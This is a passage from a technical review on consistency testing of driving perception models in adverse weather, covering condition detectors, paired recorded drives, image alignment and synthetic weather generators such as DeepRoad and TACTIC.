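The detector outputs a single score, so a tester can't tell whether an image of light rain at dusk is somewhat unfamiliar because of the rain, the dusk or an unusual building. It accepted at most 1% of images from the Indian Driving Dataset, which differ from the familiar images in place and objects as well as weather. A tester could learn more by measuring an image's distance to separate reference sets for rain, dusk, fog and other conditions. Light rain at dusk might then be fairly close to both the rain and dusk sets. However, each set would have to include many places and cameras, or the detector would confuse weather with the source of the images, as *DeepRoad*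 did.

### Questions to a vision-language model

A vision-language model can name conditions without training on labelled weather images, and the tester can add a new condition by editing the question. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026), a study from Volkswagen and several partners, tested how well this works. The team collected 2,320 images, 10 for each of 232 features that can matter to an operational design domain. Twelve of the features were weather conditions, and the others included road markings, signs and road damage.

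GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. Given a plain list of all 232 labels, it chose the right one for 40% of images. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers split the task among five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather, and told each to reason step by step. For weather, the model had to give evidence of rain, snow or poor visibility, then the main phenomenon, then its intensity (light, moderate or heavy). If unsure, it could return two labels in order of confidence. This would suit light rain at dusk, but most of the images showed daytime scenes, so the study provides little evidence about dusk.

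Some multi-stage prompts made the results worse. Asking for the road type first, and then only for features that fit it, reduced the share to 22%, because a mistake in the first answer ruled out the right label in the second. A metamorphic test that chooses its relation from a detected condition can have the same problem.

With the best prompt, the four models differed more on weather than overall:

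| Model | Right label found, all features | Right label found, weather |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 77% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 32% |

The study used only 120 weather images, so Llama's lead over Gemini amounts to about 10 images. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The study gave each image only one correct label, so it could not count wrong labels that a model added. In a second experiment on street objects, Gemini found 97.7% of the labelled objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. A tester choosing comparable pairs needs to know both rates for weather.

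Ünal and colleagues conclude that 73% is not enough for a sensor that works alone in a car, but that the models could be useful for offline work in which people can correct mistakes. Metamorphic testing is usually done offline, so a lower standard could be enough, depending on how many wrong pairs the tester can tolerate.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, used a simpler set of labels to adjust a simulated car's speed and following distance to the conditions. Their model, the open-source Qwen3-VL-8B, fills in four fields for each image. They tested it first without special training, then after fine-tuning it on images from the driving simulator CARLA:

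| Field | Possible labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface | Dry, wet, snow | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| Weather | Clear, heavy rain, dense fog | 56.7% | 99.8% |
| Time of day | Day, night | 98.3% | 100% |
| Artificial light | None, partial, strong | 76.6% | 99.1% |
| All four correct | | 42.5% | 98.3% |

The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, so 98.3% is an upper estimate of accuracy on real streets. A tester also needs correct labels for both images of a pair. If errors on the two images are independent, about 18% of pairs will have every field right at 42.5% accuracy per image, and about 97% will at 98.3%.

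The four fields can record mixtures such as a wet road at night in clear weather, and the prompt includes rules for doubtful cases. For example, a wet road with no falling rain counts as clear weather. But the model must label the weather "clear" or "heavy rain" and the time "day" or "night", with no option for light rain or dusk, so two nearly identical images of the same drizzle could get different labels. Yang and colleagues chose labels for conditions available in their simulator, where this is not a problem. On real recordings, the tester would need intermediate labels or a way to mark an image as uncertain.

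### Linking conditions to a detector's errors

A condition label would be even more useful if it predicted when the perception model fails. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) looked for links between image conditions and detection failures in BDD100K. They described each image by its weather, scene and time-of-day tags, and by five measured properties, including brightness, contrast and blur. They then ran a YOLOv5 detector on each image and recorded whether it missed an object.

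From about 6,100 images, their algorithm formed 10 groups of similar conditions, each with a typical example at its centre. It attached a rule to each group, of the form "if the conditions resemble this example, expect the detector to be reliable" (or unreliable). An image can belong to several groups to different degrees:

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

Here o is the list of values for the image, p is the list for the group's central example, and σ² measures how spread out the group is. Membership is 1 at the centre and falls to 0.5 at distance σ. This fuzzy membership handles mixed conditions well. For example, light rain at dusk could belong partly to a rainy group and partly to an overcast-evening group.

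Two of the 10 groups were unreliable. One centred on a very dark city street on a clear night, with a brightness of 18, and the other on an overcast city street by day, with a brightness of 111. The researchers excluded both from a proposed operational design domain, then tested whether the rules could warn of missed objects in new images from that domain.

The rules gave few useful warnings. They correctly warned of a missed object in 1.75% of images but gave no warning for 39.7% of images in which the detector had missed something, so they caught about 4% of the failures. Their warnings were right 55% of the time, compared with 46% for a monitor that gave warnings at random. For the most dangerous failure in the study, missing a stopped car ahead, they caught none. (The figures are approximate. The caught and uncaught failures should add up to the same total for every monitor in the comparison,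 but the totals range from 40% to 47% of images.)

Salvi and colleagues stress that the rules are easy to understand and rarely interrupt driving unnecessarily, and argue that excluding the two unreliable groups beforehand left less for the rules to catch. The detector still missed at least one object in about 41% of the remaining images. Condition tags and average brightness therefore seem to predict individual misses poorly, probably because misses depend more on how small, distant or hidden each object is. The researchers note that the rules can be no better than the human tags they rely on.

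### What detection errors cost

When a condition detector selects pairs for a consistency check, it can mistakenly reject a comparable pair, which loses a test, or admit a pair that is not comparable, which may cause a false alarm.

Suppose a tester has 10,000 candidate pairs, of which 2,000 are comparable. The perception model makes an error on 2% of the comparable pairs, or 40 real errors. Half of the other 8,000 pairs produce different outputs for legitimate reasons, such as a car leaving the scene or being hidden by fog. That adds 4,000 false alarms.

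| Condition detector | Real errors found | False alarms | Real errors among violations | Violations among admitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4,000 | 1% | 40% |
| Admits 90% of comparable and 5% of other pairs | 36 | 200 | 15% (36 of 236) | 11% |
| Admits 90% of comparable and 0.5% of other pairs | 36 | 20 | 64% (36 of 56) | 3% |

Without a detector, the tester would have to inspect about 100 violations to find each real error. A detector that wrongly admits only 5% of non-comparable pairs still leaves more than five false alarms for every real error, because these pairs are four times as common as comparable ones and produce different outputs much more often. Anyone who took the 11% violation rate among admitted pairs as the model's error rate would overestimate it more than fivefold.

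Admitting more of the comparable pairs helps much less. If the detector admitted all the comparable pairs and still admitted 5% of the others, the share of real errors would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it instead admitted 35% of the other pairs, the rate at which Keser and colleagues' detector accepted rain images, the share would fall from 15% to about 2.5%. The rate of wrongly admitted pairs is therefore the first thing to measure, and the Volkswagen study's figures for correct labels do not include it.

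The accuracy required of the detector also depends on the perception model's error rate. If the model improved until it erred on only 0.2% of comparable pairs, the better detector in the table would yield 3.6 real errors on average and still 20 false alarms. The share of real errors would fall from 64% to 15% with the same detector.

The tester can also improve the candidate pairs by carefully matching camera positions beforehand. Suppose this made 8,000 of the 10,000 pairs comparable. With the original error rate of 2%, even the detector that wrongly admits 5% would yield 144 real errors and 50 false alarms, so 74% of the reported errors would be real.

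### When the detector and the perception model fail together

The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent of the perception model's. The detector rejects 200 of the 2,000 comparable pairs, and if these are a random sample, they include about 4 of the 40 real errors. The tester can make up for this loss by collecting about 11% more pairs.

The same kinds of image may cause errors in both the perception model and the condition detector. For example, low sun on a wet road may wash out part of an image, so that the perception model misses a pedestrian whom people can see clearly and the detector labels the image as dense fog. Because the test makes no comparison in dense fog, it skips the pair and never records the missed pedestrian.

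If 30 of the 40 errors fall among the 200 rejected pairs, only 10 remain in the 1,800 comparable pairs that the detector admits. The measured error rate is then about 0.6%, although the true rate is 2%. A separate test of the detector would not reveal the problem, because the detector's accuracy is the same as before. Collecting more pairs would not help either, because the detector would keep removing the same kind of failure. The opposite mistake is easier to notice. If the detector labels a foggy image as clear, and the perception model no longer detects cars that the fog has hidden, the test raises a false alarm that a person can see and dismiss.

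The two systems are likely to share errors when they use the same evidence. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) built a monitor that uses the internal features of a YOLOv10 person detector as input. They degraded photographs in 17 ways, including blur, noise and weather effects, and trained the monitor to predict from a single image how many people the detector would find and how many false detections it would make. Adjusting the detector's confidence threshold based on these predictions raised its average F1 score from 0.641 to 0.660, matching the score from using the best threshold for each kind of degradation when the true kind was known.

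Such a monitor is useful for running a detector but would be a poor way to choose test pairs, because it could remove the detector's failures from the test, as DeepTest's filter can. The same is true of the fuzzy rules of Salvi and colleagues. A manufacturer can reasonably use them to exclude very dark city streets from a car's operating conditions, but a tester should not use them to label those images "not comparable".

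Using a different network for the condition detector reduces the overlap but may not remove it. Keser and colleagues used features from Grounding DINO to filter out unfamiliar images and tested whether this helped a separate segmentation model. Both the filter and the segmentation model were trained on Cityscapes, and the test images came from India. As the filter became stricter, the segmentation model's average intersection over union rose from 43.6% on all images to 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The filter therefore tended to remove the images on which the segmentation model did worst. A safety monitor in a car should do this, but a test that skipped those images would overstate the segmentation model's performance.

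Evidence from outside the image is a better safeguard. The sun's elevation and readings from a rain gauge or roadside visibility sensor do not depend on how the picture looks. The instruments can also be wrong, but their errors are less likely to coincide with the images that the perception model gets wrong. Ouattara and colleagues are building a dataset that links road-camera images to measurements from nearby weather stations, partly because human labels for intensity are so uncertain.

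The tester can also run the consistency check on rejected pairs and inspect some of the violations, though this takes a lot of work. In the example with shared errors and the better detector, the rejected pairs would contain about 3,980 legitimate differences and 30 real errors. A random sample of 400 violations would include only about three real errors on average. Starting with pairs on which two independent sources disagree would be more efficient, such as an image labelled "dense fog" when the roadside sensor measured 2 km of visibility.

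## Can recorded drives supply the same scene in different conditions?

The simplest way to get a sunny and a foggy view of one street is to drive along it twice. Several research groups have recorded the same routes in different weather and light, so the fog, snow and darkness in their images are real, unlike those in simulated pairs. But two images of the same place may have different viewpoints, and even when the viewpoints match, the cars and people may differ.

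### Driving a route again

Sakaridis and colleagues built the ACDC dataset by driving through Switzerland at night and in fog, rain and snow, then driving every route again in clear daylight. Their camera logged its GPS position, and a program matched the two sequences of positions to minimize the total distance between matched positions. When a route loops back on itself, matching whole sequences works better than picking the nearest position for each frame, because the nearest position may belong to another pass through the same junction. This gave each of the 4,006 night and bad-weather images a counterpart taken in clear daylight.

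The team describe the two viewpoints as only approximately the same. GPS can identify the frame taken closest to a given point, but it can't correct for the car driving nearer the kerb the second time. GPS is also imprecise. *DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports alignment errors of metres in Dark Zurich, an older day-and-night dataset that also relied on GPS.

ACDC's pairs also differ in camera position: the camera was in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. If a detector misses an object only in the rainy view, a drop or a reflection on the glass may be hiding it. That would still matter for a car whose camera sits behind the windscreen, but it is a different problem from rain in the air.

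Two other datasets record the car's position much more precisely. *Ithaca365* (Diaz-Ruiz, Xia and colleagues, 2022) covers 40 drives of a 15 km loop over a year and a half, in sun, cloud, rain, snow and darkness. The loop passes through a university campus, a town centre, a highway and rural roads. *Boreas* (Burnett, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) contains 44 drives totalling 350 km, most of them on one route in Toronto, recorded between November 2020 and November 2021. The position error in *Boreas* is usually below 5 cm, but it can reach 20 to 40 cm between tall buildings. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026) adds 643 km on other routes, with about six drives per route and different weather in some cases. Its positions come from satellite, motion and wheel sensors, not from the camera or lidar.

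Even when instruments record a car's position to within 5 cm, the driver can pass half a metre to one side of the earlier path. The tester can use the recorded positions to reject the pair or correct for the offset, which is much harder with ACDC's GPS.

A route with many drives also provides a control. For one experiment, Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues used 590 locations and 25 drives, or five images per location in each of five conditions. Each location therefore gives 250 pairs of images from different conditions and 50 pairs from the same condition. Suppose a relation fails on 36% of the sun–snow pairs but also on 30% of the sun–sun pairs (these rates are invented). Most of the failures then come from changed traffic, poor alignment or a detector that is unstable in any weather, rather than from snow. ACDC has only one clear image for each adverse one, so a tester cannot measure this baseline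 failure rate.

### How far apart can the cameras be?

If the camera moves sideways by a distance d, an object at distance Z shifts in the image by

Δx = f · d / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an offset of 0.5 m moves an object 20 m away by 25 pixels. If its box is 40 pixels wide, the two boxes overlap over 15 pixels and together cover 65, so their intersection over union is 15/65, or 0.23. The detector found the object correctly both times, yet the pair fails the usual threshold of 0.5.

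A longer lens or a more distant object doesn't change this result. The width of the box is f · W / Z, where W is the real width of the object, so f and Z cancel:

IoU = (W − d) / (W + d)

The formula is for flat objects facing the camera and for two cameras pointing in the same direction. Some typical widths give these values:

| Object | Offset 5 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 0.6 m wide | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
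| Cyclist, 0.8 m | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Car from behind, 1.8 m | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Lorry from behind, 2.5 m | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

An offset passes at 0.5 only if it is no more than a third of the object's width, which is 60 cm for a car but only 20 cm for a pedestrian. So the same pair of images can be aligned closely enough to compare detections of cars but not of pedestrians. A tester who ignored this would find far more violations for pedestrians and might conclude that the detector handles them badly in fog.

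Small differences in direction matter too. If the recording car points one degree further to the right on the second drive, everything in the image shifts by about 17 pixels, whatever its distance. Another car 20 m away is 90 pixels wide and still passes, with an intersection over union of 0.67. At 60 m it is 30 pixels wide, and the value falls to 0.26. Offsets along the road matter much less. Moving the camera half a metre closer to an object 20 m straight ahead widens a 40-pixel box by only one pixel.

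Wang and colleagues removed most of the offset by using an automated car to repeat each route. On a closed test field in China, a person first drove the route at about 9 miles per hour, and the car then followed the recorded path once by day and once at night. The car located itself by comparing lidar scans with a detailed map, and the team paired images only if their recorded positions were within 5 cm. At that distance, even a pedestrian's bounding box has an intersection over union of 0.85 between the two images.

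The field also let them control what was in the scene. They parked cars in the same spots for both drives, so a detector that finds a car by day should find it again at night if it is still visible. But staff and other test vehicles sometimes came into view. Four people spent five hours each, or about five seconds per pair, removing pairs with different moving objects or poor alignment, and kept 9,538 of the 13,811 pairs. They discarded 31% even though the site was closed to traffic, and the share would presumably be much higher on an ordinary street.

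### What changes between two drives

Even a perfectly aligned pair supports a relation only for things that stayed where they were. A tester could sort the outputs roughly like this:

| Part of the scene | What two drives should agree on |
|---|---|
| Buildings, poles, traffic signs | Class and position |
| Road and pavement | Extent, though snow may hide the edges |
| Trees and grass | Location, but not outline, because leaves fall and snow covers grass |
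| Parked cars | Class and position, if they have not moved |
| Moving vehicles and pedestrians | Nothing |
| Shadows, puddles and reflections | That they are not objects |

Shadows belong in the table because they can expose real errors. If a detector reports an obstacle where a tree casts a shadow on a sunny day, but reports nothing there on a cloudy day, the difference is a real violation.

Parked cars are the most useful of the uncertain cases. A driver who records a street at dusk and again two hours later will probably find many of the same cars, but six months later almost none will be left. Ithaca365 and Boreas also include lidar, which could show whether a car-sized object stood at the same spot on both drives. Bad weather affects lidar too, and in Boreas, falling snow fills the scans with false points. Snow changes the radar scans little, so they might be a better check.

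Road extent is a good candidate for a consistency check because it hardly ever changes. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues trained networks to mark the whole road, including the parts hidden under snow or behind cars. Their better network, trained on sunny images only, produced these scores (the intersection over union with the true road area):

| Test images | Road within 30 m | Road beyond 30 m |
|---|---|---|
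| Sunny | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Cloudy | 92.0% | 51.7% |
| Rainy | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Snowy | 88.7% | 47.0% |
| Night | 90.0% | 46.7% |

This test measured accuracy against labels, using images from the same places in every condition. A different mix of streets therefore cannot explain the drop, as it could when Mahin and colleagues compared images from BDD100K and ACDC. A label-free check should treat near and distant road separately, because most road pixels in an image belong to the first few metres, and two outputs can agree well overall while disagreeing about the road farther ahead. In these results, the sunny output is also often wrong beyond 30 m, which makes it a poor reference for the snowy one at that distance.

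### The dispute over ACDC's pairs

In *WeatherProof*, Gella, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that ACDC's pairs have "major differences in semantic information and scene structure" and are unsuitable for training methods that need paired images. They list ACDC as not paired in a comparison of datasets. In a second paper also called *WeatherProof*, Gella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "paired" only for clear and bad-weather images with minimal differences in the underlying scene.

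For their own dataset, they selected 147,800 training images and 26,200 test images from two earlier collections, GT-RAIN and WeatherStream. Both images in a pair share the same segmentation labels. If the match is as close as they report, any gap in a model's accuracy between the two images must come almost entirely from the weather.

However, it is not a driving dataset. The images show towns and natural landscapes around the world, taken with many different cameras, and such close alignment suggests that the cameras were standing still. The ten labelled classes include roads, buildings, trees and several kinds of terrain, but no vehicles, people or traffic signs. A tester could use the pairs to check whether a model still recognises a road or a building in the rain, but not whether it detects pedestrians. The results also might not carry over to the view from a moving car with a wet windscreen.

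The pairs also often show mixed weather, since rain and snow tend to come with fog. In examples from the 2024 paper, a segmentation model's accuracy typically fell further in mixed weather than in a single kind. A tester who labelled these pairs "rain" would blame the rain for losses that the fog partly caused.

ACDC's paired images do differ, but the criticism overstates how much this matters for training. In *Refign*, Bruggemann, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) used the pairs to adapt a segmentation model to bad weather, and its average intersection over union rose from 55.4% to 65.5%. Errors in some pairs partly average out during training, but in a consistency test every misaligned pedestrian could cause a false alarm.

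### Aligning the views and its costs

Bruggemann and colleagues dealt with the different viewpoints by warping. For every pixel in the bad-weather image, a neural network estimates where the same point appears in the clear image and how reliable that match is. It can then move the perception model's output for the clear image into the bad-weather view.

One of their experiments shows how much alignment matters. To create training labels for the bad-weather image, they combined the model's outputs for the two views in three ways. The figures are the resulting intersection over union:

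| Way of combining the outputs | All classes | Cars | People | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no alignment | 26.8% | 23.8% | 6.9% | 64.3% |
| Average after warping | 48.7% | 52.7% | 12.8% | 86.9% |
| Warping, with less weight on unreliable matches | 58.3% | 78.9% | 46.0% | 67.6% |

Warping alone did little for people, presumably because the second image showed different people. The reliability estimate helped because the network usually has low confidence where something has moved. But it also has low confidence on plain surfaces such as road and sky, where one patch looks much like the next, and the result for roads got worse. A tester who compared only the reliable matches would avoid many false alarms from traffic but would also leave out much of the road. Bruggemann and colleagues solved this with a separate rule for large static classes, and a tester would need something similar.

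Warping is also not precise enough for small objects. On road images from Pittsburgh, the network placed 88% of the test points within 5 pixels of their correct positions. On a harder set from Oxford, it placed 37% within 5 pixels and 58% within 10. Even a 5-pixel error is too large for a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide.

Künzel, Hilsmann and Eisert (2023), in *BTSeg*, also warped ACDC's images and then cropped them to the area that both views covered. Of the 400 training pairs per condition, they kept 370 for rain, 346 for night, 319 for snow and 277 for fog. They discarded the most pairs for fog, so filtering may leave too few pairs in the condition where they are needed, and those that remain may be only the clearer ones. Like a condition detector, the alignment network may reject the images on which the perception model fails.

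In Künzel and colleagues' experiment, warping raised the average result only from 64.2% to 65.5%, probably because they compared features averaged over the whole image, where a shift of a few pixels makes little difference. A tester can similarly tolerate poor alignment by comparing only coarse outputs, such as whether the image contains a traffic light, but then can't tell which light the model missed.

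Another remedy is to ignore the pixels near the edges of objects. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) describes how annotators used daytime views to label parts of night images that were too dark to make out. Because the camera positions did not match exactly, they drew these regions cautiously and could leave unlabelled strips along the boundaries. Ignoring such strips removes little of a building, but a 10-pixel strip on each side removes all of a pedestrian who is 20 pixels wide.

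### Matching points in three dimensions

Larsson, Stenborg and colleagues (2019), in *A Cross-Season Correspondence Dataset for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, matched the scenes in 3D instead of comparing how the images look. They used recordings of an 8.5 km route in Pittsburgh and a 10 km route in Oxford, each made over 12 months. Their method has four steps:

1. Work out the position of the camera for every image, using one coordinate system for all drives.
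2. Build a cloud of 3D points for each drive, which describes the surfaces along the route.
3. Pair a point from one drive with a point from another if each is the other's nearest neighbour. Discard the pair if the points are further apart than 1% of their distance from the camera (10 cm at 10 m).
4. Project both points into their images to find two pixels that show the same spot.

This produced 28,766 image pairs for Pittsburgh and 6,511 for Oxford, with thousands of matched pixels in each pair. The Oxford pairs include dawn, dusk, snow and rain at night. The cameras could be up to 0.5 m apart in Pittsburgh and 2 m apart in Oxford, but a sideways offset is no longer a problem because the method finds the right pixel for each spot even when it has shifted.

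The tolerance in the third step still allows some error. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 1% of the distance corresponds to as much as 10 pixels in the image. An error of that size is harmless in the middle of a wall but can put a point on the wrong side of a thin pole. Such errors may also explain part of the poor warping result for Oxford, because Bruggemann and colleagues took their test points from this dataset.

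The source of the 3D points determines what a test would cover. For Pittsburgh, Larsson and colleagues reconstructed the points from the photographs, so a wall too dark to see would get few points. This limits the test to visible surfaces, but it may also leave out difficult surfaces that a person could still recognise. The Oxford photographs were too blurred and overexposed for this, so the team used lidar. Lidar also measures walls that the camera cannot see at night, so the tester would need to check visibility separately.

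A tester could also compare detected objects in 3D. If a model estimates a parked car's position, the tester can convert the estimate from each drive into map coordinates and check whether the two agree, within a tolerance that allows for the model's errors. In a night-time test by Wang and colleagues, a camera-based detector misplaced objects by about 0.8 m on average. With a tolerance of 1 or 2 m, the tester could still tell apart most cars parked in a row, but not people standing in a group.

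### Matching by content

A tester could look for two different places with similar contents instead of returning to the same one. A scene graph describes a scene as objects and the relations between them, such as "car directly ahead of the test car" or "pedestrian near the car". *Towards Traffic Scene Description* (2021) proposes such a graph for comparing traffic scenes regardless of location. In *Traffic Scene Similarity*, Zipfl, Jarosch and Zöllner (2023) trained a network to group similar graphs so that engineers can avoid redundant tests. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares recorded scenes with typical ones to find which situations a dataset covers.

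In *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026) added weather to scene graphs built from 850 driving recordings of 15 seconds each. They used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to identify the weather and road surface. Measured against human labels, its F1 scores were 0.94 for weather and 0.98 for road surface. They wanted to search a dataset for particular situations, such as a car cutting in, but the same search could return examples in both sun and rain.

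Such matches are much too loose for a consistency check. In the basic version of the graphs, "near" covers distances from 18 to 30 m. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide appears 100 pixels wide at 18 m and 60 pixels wide at 30 m. The cars may also differ in colour and the streets in lighting, so the tester cannot require equal bounding boxes, only that the detector finds a car ahead in both scenes.

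A worse problem arises if the perception model under test also supplies the graph. Suppose a foggy street contains a car and a pedestrian, and the model misses the pedestrian. The graph then contains only a car, so the search returns a sunny street with only a car. The model's outputs for the two scenes agree and the test passes, because the error changed which scene the tester compares. Using another detector to produce the graph reduces this risk. Ramdhan and colleagues improved their graphs with existing annotations of each object's position and movement, but a tester who has such annotations could measure the model's accuracy directly.

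### Label-free checks on recorded pairs

None of the studies described here checks whether a finished perception model's outputs agree across paired recordings of the same scene in different weather. Most use labels even when they have repeated drives. For example, *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) covers campus, highway, residential and rural routes, but evaluates detectors on 750 hand-labelled images.

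The closest work is by Larsson and colleagues, who trained a segmentation network to give matched pixels the same class, a metamorphic relation used as a training goal. They skipped any pixel the network classified as a person, rider or vehicle in the clear image. They also had to add a few roughly labelled images from each city, because the network could otherwise satisfy the relation by giving every pixel the same class.

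Bruggemann and colleagues later compared the results of a standard network and three versions trained with the matches. On the Oxford images, the standard network scored 45.8%, and the three versions scored between 50.6% and 55.4%. On the Pittsburgh images, the standard network scored 73.6%, and the three versions scored between 72.4% and 79.3%. Training for consistency therefore usually made the network more accurate, although one version did slightly worse on the Pittsburgh images. This suggests that many of the original disagreements were real errors.

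To turn this into a test, a tester would only need to run a finished model on both images and count how often matched pixels on fixed objects receive different classes. The Pittsburgh data alone would allow about 470 million comparisons, but far fewer would be independent, since thousands of the matched pixels may lie on a single wall. The test would not cover pedestrians or moving cars.

Other studies check consistency without labels and without having to match separate drives. *Failing to Learn* (2017) compares a detector's outputs on successive video frames and on the left and right images of a stereo camera. The stereo images are close to an ideal pair for comparison because they show the same objects, including pedestrians, at the same moment from a known distance apart. They also share the same weather, so a tester would not notice a grey car that the detector misses in both foggy images,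 but could still compare the rate of disagreement in sun with the rate in fog. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey, describes a system that used a robot's earlier visits to a place to predict how well its pedestrian detector would work there. It used repeated routes to decide when the robot could operate on its own, rather than to compare two outputs.

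ACDC's labels would make it a good dataset for testing a label-free check. They are public for 2,006 of the adverse images, and each image comes with a mask of the regions that annotators could not identify from that image alone. A tester could align the pairs, run the check on fixed classes without using the labels, and then use the labels and masks to find which violations were real errors, which came from poor alignment and which fell in masked regions. The labels would also show errors that the check missed because the model made the same mistake in both views. The tester could then use the rates of these outcomes to interpret violations in the much larger, unlabelled collections of repeated drives.

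## Can simulated or edited images supply the matching scene?

A tester who cannot record the same traffic twice can use software to add rain, snow, fog or darkness to a sunny photograph, or use a simulator to render one street in several kinds of weather. In principle, every car and pedestrian stays in place, so the test can cover moving objects, which is almost never possible with two recorded drives. However, the tester must also check what else the software changed.

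| Method | What it holds fixed | What may change by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay filter | Position and shape of every object | Visibility, because the added layer may hide an object completely |
| Image-to-image translation network | Rough layout, as learned in training | Objects may vanish, appear or change shape |
| Diffusion editing | Outlines, or the pixels in a protected area | Small objects and anything outside the protected area |
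| Editing based on scene geometry | Estimated distances and surfaces | Places where the estimate is wrong, and fine detail |
| Simulator | Exact layout and camera position | Traffic, if the simulation keeps running between the two images |

### Overlay filters

An overlay filter draws haze, streaks or flakes over a photograph. DeepTest made its fog and rain this way. *DeepRoad* objects that DeepTest's fog did not vary with distance and that its rain was only a set of lines, whereas real rain also wets the windscreen and blurs the view.

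Distance matters because fog weakens the light from an object by a factor of

t = e^(−βd)

where d is the distance to the object and β measures how thick the fog is. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, so a visibility of 50 m means that β is about 0.06 per metre. A car at 10 m then keeps 55% of its contrast, a car at 25 m keeps 22%, and a car at 85 m keeps less than 1%. A uniform haze that leaves 22% everywhere would make the nearest car too faint and reveal the farthest one, which real fog would hide. The test could therefore raise false alarms about near objects and also demand detections that no real foggy image would support.

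Fixed-strength filters cause particular trouble with small objects such as traffic lights. *TigAug* applied 12 kinds of change, including rain, snow, fog, lens flare and blur, to two collections of traffic light images and ran four detectors on the results. Mean average precision, measured against the existing labels, fell by 39.8% on average. Among the weather changes, fog caused the largest drop, 50.3%.

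Graduate students then spent two person-months sorting the altered images from the larger collection, and judged 27.9% of them unnatural. The share was below 10% for rain but at least 32% for snow and for fog. In most of the unnatural snow and fog images, the added layer hid the traffic lights so thoroughly that people could not recognise them. These hidden lights therefore account for part of the accuracy drop in fog, and the detectors lost less accuracy once the team removed the unnatural images.

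The team nevertheless concludes that the images need no manual cleaning, because detectors retrained on the uncleaned images did about as well on natural images as those retrained on cleaned ones. But images that do no harm in training can still cause false alarms in a consistency test, as with ACDC's misaligned pairs.

### DeepRoad's generator

In 2018, *DeepRoad* replaced filters with UNIT, a neural network that learns what snow and rain look like without needing matching pairs of images. The team trained it on Udacity's sunny images, 1,000 YouTube frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain.

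UNIT rests on the assumption that a sunny and a snowy view of one scene should have the same internal description, or latent code. The set of all possible codes is the shared latent space. To turn a sunny image x into a snowy one, the network takes two steps:

1. An encoder for sunny images converts x into a code, z = E₁(x).
2. A generator for snowy images draws a picture from the same code, G₂(z).

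No real snowy version of x exists to compare the result with, so the training relies on three indirect goals. Each encoder must work with the generator for its own kind of weather to reproduce the images it receives. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated snow from real snow, and the generator learns to fool it. Finally, an image that goes from sun to snow and back should return to its original form:

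G₁(E₂(G₂(E₁(x)))) ≈ x

This last goal penalizes the network for dropping a car, because the car must reappear when the image is converted back. But training only reduces such errors on average. The team warn that trees or cars may be missing from generated images, which could undermine the test. A missing tree may not matter to the steering models they tested, but if a car is missing, an object detector that correctly finds nothing there will fail the test. The team had no objective measure of image quality and only printed examples for readers to judge.

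They counted a violation whenever a model's steering angles for the original and generated images differed by more than a chosen bound:

| Model | Snow, 10° bound | Snow, 40° bound | Rain, 10° bound | Rain, 40° bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn has exactly 5,279 violations for rain at each of the 10°, 20°, 30° and 40° thresholds. This is strange because a higher threshold should exclude the milder cases, as it does for Chauffeur. Unless the table contains a mistake, every rain image that changed Autumn's steering angle by more than 10° also changed it by more than 40°.

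The team do not explain this. The rain count may come mainly from one of their two test videos, which has 5,614 frames. Autumn would then have failed on about 94% of that video, perhaps by producing the same extreme angle each time. Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent movement between successive frames, but DeepRoad generates each frame separately. The rain texture could therefore change abruptly between frames and look like violent movement. In that case, the generator would have caused the violations. Running Autumn on real video of rain would help test this explanation.

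### Searching for the most difficult weather

DeepRoad produces only one snowy version of each image. Real snow varies, and some kinds may cause far more errors than others. *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) describes TACTIC, which searches for those kinds. Its generator, MUNIT, splits an image into a content code, for features such as the road and trees, and a style code, for features such as the light, clouds and amount of rain. TACTIC keeps the content code and varies the style code.

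The search starts with a random style and makes a slightly altered copy. TACTIC applies both to the test images, keeps the one with the higher score, and repeats this until 100 attempts in a row bring no improvement. The score rises when the steering angles change more and when the images trigger new patterns of activity in the model, which helps the search find different kinds of error. Finding one style took about 15 hours.

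For one steering model in rain, four styles found this way produced 9,795 violations of a 10° bound in 22,456 images, averaged over 10 runs. Four random styles produced 1,485. With a 40° bound, the counts were 688 and 0.

These counts come from the worst rain the search could find, so they don't show how often ordinary rain would disrupt the model's output. The search may also favor faults in the generator, because a style that smears the edge of the road changes the steering angle as effectively as realistic rain that the model handles badly.

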